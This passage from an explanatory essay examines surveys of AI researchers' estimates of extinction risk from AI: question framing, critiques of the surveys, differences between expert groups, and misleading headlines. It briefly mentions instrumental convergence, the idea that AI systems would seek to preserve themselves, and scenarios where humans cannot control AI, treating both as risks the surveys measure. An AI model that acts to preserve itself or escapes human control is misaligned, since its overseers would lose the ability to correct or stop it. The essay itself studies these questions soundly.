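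Experts' opinions about risk are also consistent with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Those who thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks also tended to believe that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. Invented answers would be unlikely to show this pattern. But 63 percent of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves, and it is central to the case for worrying about extinction. Many experts thus have real attitudes to the danger without having studied the arguments in detail, and such attitudes don't correspond to an exact percentage.

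How much this matters depends on how the figures are used. Grace's first reason for publishing them, in AI Impacts' FAQ, is to refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The figures can be very inaccurate and still serve that purpose. About a quarter of respondents answered 19 percent or more to the direct question. If every answer were four times too high, which is roughly how much the answers about tasks and occupations differed, those respondents' corrected estimates would still be about 5 percent or more. But an error of that size could change a decision about whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and following them up with dedicated analysis.

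### When will machines have experiences?

Framing changes experts' forecasts more on some subjects than on others. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when there will be an AI system that can perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Like AI Impacts, they gave some respondents dates and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for dates.

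When respondents were given fixed dates, the median probability was 1 percent for 2024, 25 percent for 2034 and 70 percent for 2100. When they were given fixed probabilities, the median year was 2030 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent. So the chance of such a system by 2100 was 70 percent with fixed dates and 90 percent with fixed probabilities. A straight line between the fixed-date answers reaches 50 percent at about 2071, two decades later than the fixed-probability answer. The difference is in the same direction as in ESPAI. However, when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the median forecasts from the two versions, they found no significant difference (p = 0.88).

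Part of the difference for 2100 may exist because respondents who had to name years couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent, and a mean of 29 percent, that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone who puts "never" above 10 percent can't coherently name a year by which the chance reaches 90 percent, so up to half of the researchers may have had no correct answer available. ESPAI's respondents could type "never", which Grace and colleagues counted as 100 million years, so the lack of that option is less likely to explain the gap between 17 and 34 years.

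### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully.

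Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show whether asking in this way leads to higher estimates.

The allocation question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, so reading its 9 percent as an overall forecast overstates the risk somewhat. That assumption can't explain the higher answers to the direct questions, which don't include it. Dietterich's objection is more convincing if it means that naming extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility.

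Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encourages baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He may be right that a vague question produces careless answers, but making it more specific wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates. The version of the question that named human inability to control AI as the cause had the highest mean.

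Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the choice of venues, which left out two leading conferences on AI ethics. The 2023 sample can't show how researchers who publish at those conferences would have answered. Their focus on present harms might lead them to give extinction a lower probability, or to put more of the 100 percent in the buckets for bad outcomes. AI Impacts could find out by inviting them and reporting their answers separately.

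### The one thing that most worries researchers

An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, reports on a survey from June and July 2024 that asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team emailed about 99,500 people who had recently published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. The team's formula gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, but AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own survey. The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

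Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, titled an article on the result *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

The data don't support that title. A question about one main worry shows what people rank first, and most people have other concerns too. Only 8.8 percent of the answers mentioned misinformation, yet 86 percent of the ESPAI respondents who rated it in 2023 saw reason for substantial or extreme concern. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation.

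With 51 categories, each share is also bound to be small. The average category received about 2.7 percent, and existential risk ranked sixteenth, slightly above that average. Separate categories covered related worries, including alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these total 12 percent, but the true combined share may be lower because one answer could count in several categories.

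A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still truthfully say that misinformation worries them most. They may think misinformation is almost certain, see it happening already and feel able to do something about it, while the extinction they have in mind might be a century away.

Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any other harm from AI could cause. If researchers ranked their worries by expected harm, far more than 3 percent should have named extinction. Either they don't rank them that way, or many don't really believe the percentage they would write down. Most people certainly don't rank their worries by expected harm, but the second explanation could also be true. Asking the same researchers both questions would help to separate the two explanations. If those who answer 20 percent name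 extinction no more often than those who answer 1 percent, the percentages probably have little to do with what people fear.

There is slight evidence that the open answers follow from beliefs about the technology. Few researchers mentioned existential risk or alignment, but the share was 5 percent among those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, compared with 1 percent among those who didn't.

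Experts' main worries and their ratings of severity can also differ within one study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let each of 272 experts choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only within their own specialty but chose their concerns from the full list.

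O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's probability questions reveal little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' opinions. This criticism is fair when a news story reduces the answers to one number, but the full results show a wide spread, with many answers at zero and others above 50 percent. An open question shows which dangers researchers think of unprompted, but not how likely they think any of them is.

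### Differences between groups

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave estimates before a summit on existential risk. Their estimates were much higher than those in ESPAI.

| Group | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
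| AI experts in the forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The safety leaders' median was five times ESPAI's, and their mean was 2.4 times ESPAI's. The lowest of their 59 answers was 5 percent, the same as ESPAI's median. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', although both groups answered the same question. For comparison, ESPAI's mean was 1.8 times as high in the plain direct question as in the worst bucket, and the fixed-date version doubled the estimated wait for HLMI. So who answers can matter more than which percentage format they use. Changing from percentages to odds had a far larger effect, but this has been tested only on the general public.

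The safety leaders' estimates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's, because the leaders could include nuclear war or pandemics in their estimates and answered more than two years later. But selection probably explains most of the difference. The organizers invited people who had made a career of preventing an AI disaster, and people rarely do that if they consider the disaster nearly impossible.

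Answers also differ widely between groups when the wording is identical. Field asked experts to rate their agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ten or so safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a poll from that year in which 70 percent of US voters agreed with the sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did.

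A small group of very worried people can noticeably raise a mean. About 10 percent of ESPAI's respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If they had answered like the safety leaders, with a mean of 34 percent, the mean for everyone else would have been about 12 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for all respondents, and the median would probably still have been 5 percent.

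Estimates from well-known individuals are even less representative. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic at more than 10 percent within a decade. These people may have good reasons for their estimates, but journalists quote them because they are prominent and worried, so their figures don't show what the field thinks.

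### Reading two headlines

Two figures from ESPAI appear especially often, "half of AI researchers give a 10 percent chance of extinction" and "average 16 percent", and each leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

| | "Half give a 10 percent chance" | "Average 16 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Direct, with human inability to control AI as the cause | Direct, about future AI advances in general |
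| Respondents | 162 authors from two venues, 2022 | 1,321 authors from six venues, 2023 |
| Statistic | Median of 10% | Mean of 16.2%; the median was 5% |
| Event | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | The same |
| Alternatives offered | None | None |
| Answers to the worst bucket that year | 48% gave at least 10% | Mean of 9% |

The claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent risk from AI spread widely after the 2022 survey. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* calls it untrue and criticizes Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari for repeating it. The claim has a basis, but it should say "at least 10 percent". It also pairs the result from the question about control with a description that fits another version of the question, for which the median was only 5 percent. The control version produced a similar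 result in the larger 2023 survey, so the 2022 figure wasn't an accident of the small sample. Across all four questions in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. An accurate headline would be "Four to five in ten AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe".

The difference between "at least 10 percent" and "more than 10 percent" also matters, because so many people answer exactly 10. Field writes that roughly 40 percent of ESPAI's respondents gave more than 10 percent. Grace and colleagues make a similar slip in their preprint, writing in one place that up to 51.4 percent estimated a chance greater than 10 percent. This can't be right, because the median for that version of the question was 10 percent, and at most half of the answers can be above the median. Elsewhere they correctly write "10% or higher".

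"Average 16 percent" is correct as a mean, but readers may take it for a typical researcher's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 100-year version better, identifying 14.4 percent as a mean and noting that individual estimates ranged from almost zero to near certainty. But it leaves out the median of 5 percent and mentions only extinction, not disempowerment.

News reports that cite the median can still misrepresent the result. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median answer as the view of the whole field. It also describes the event as AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, although the version of the question about control had a median of 10 percent. Scientific American is more accurate about the general version, reporting that half of the respondents put the probability at 5 percent or more.

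A fair report of the 16 percent figure would name the event and give both the median and the mean: "In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Half answered 5 percent or less, but some gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16 percent." If there is room, it should add that researchers gave the "extremely bad" outcome a mean of only 9 percent when they divided 100 percent among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad.
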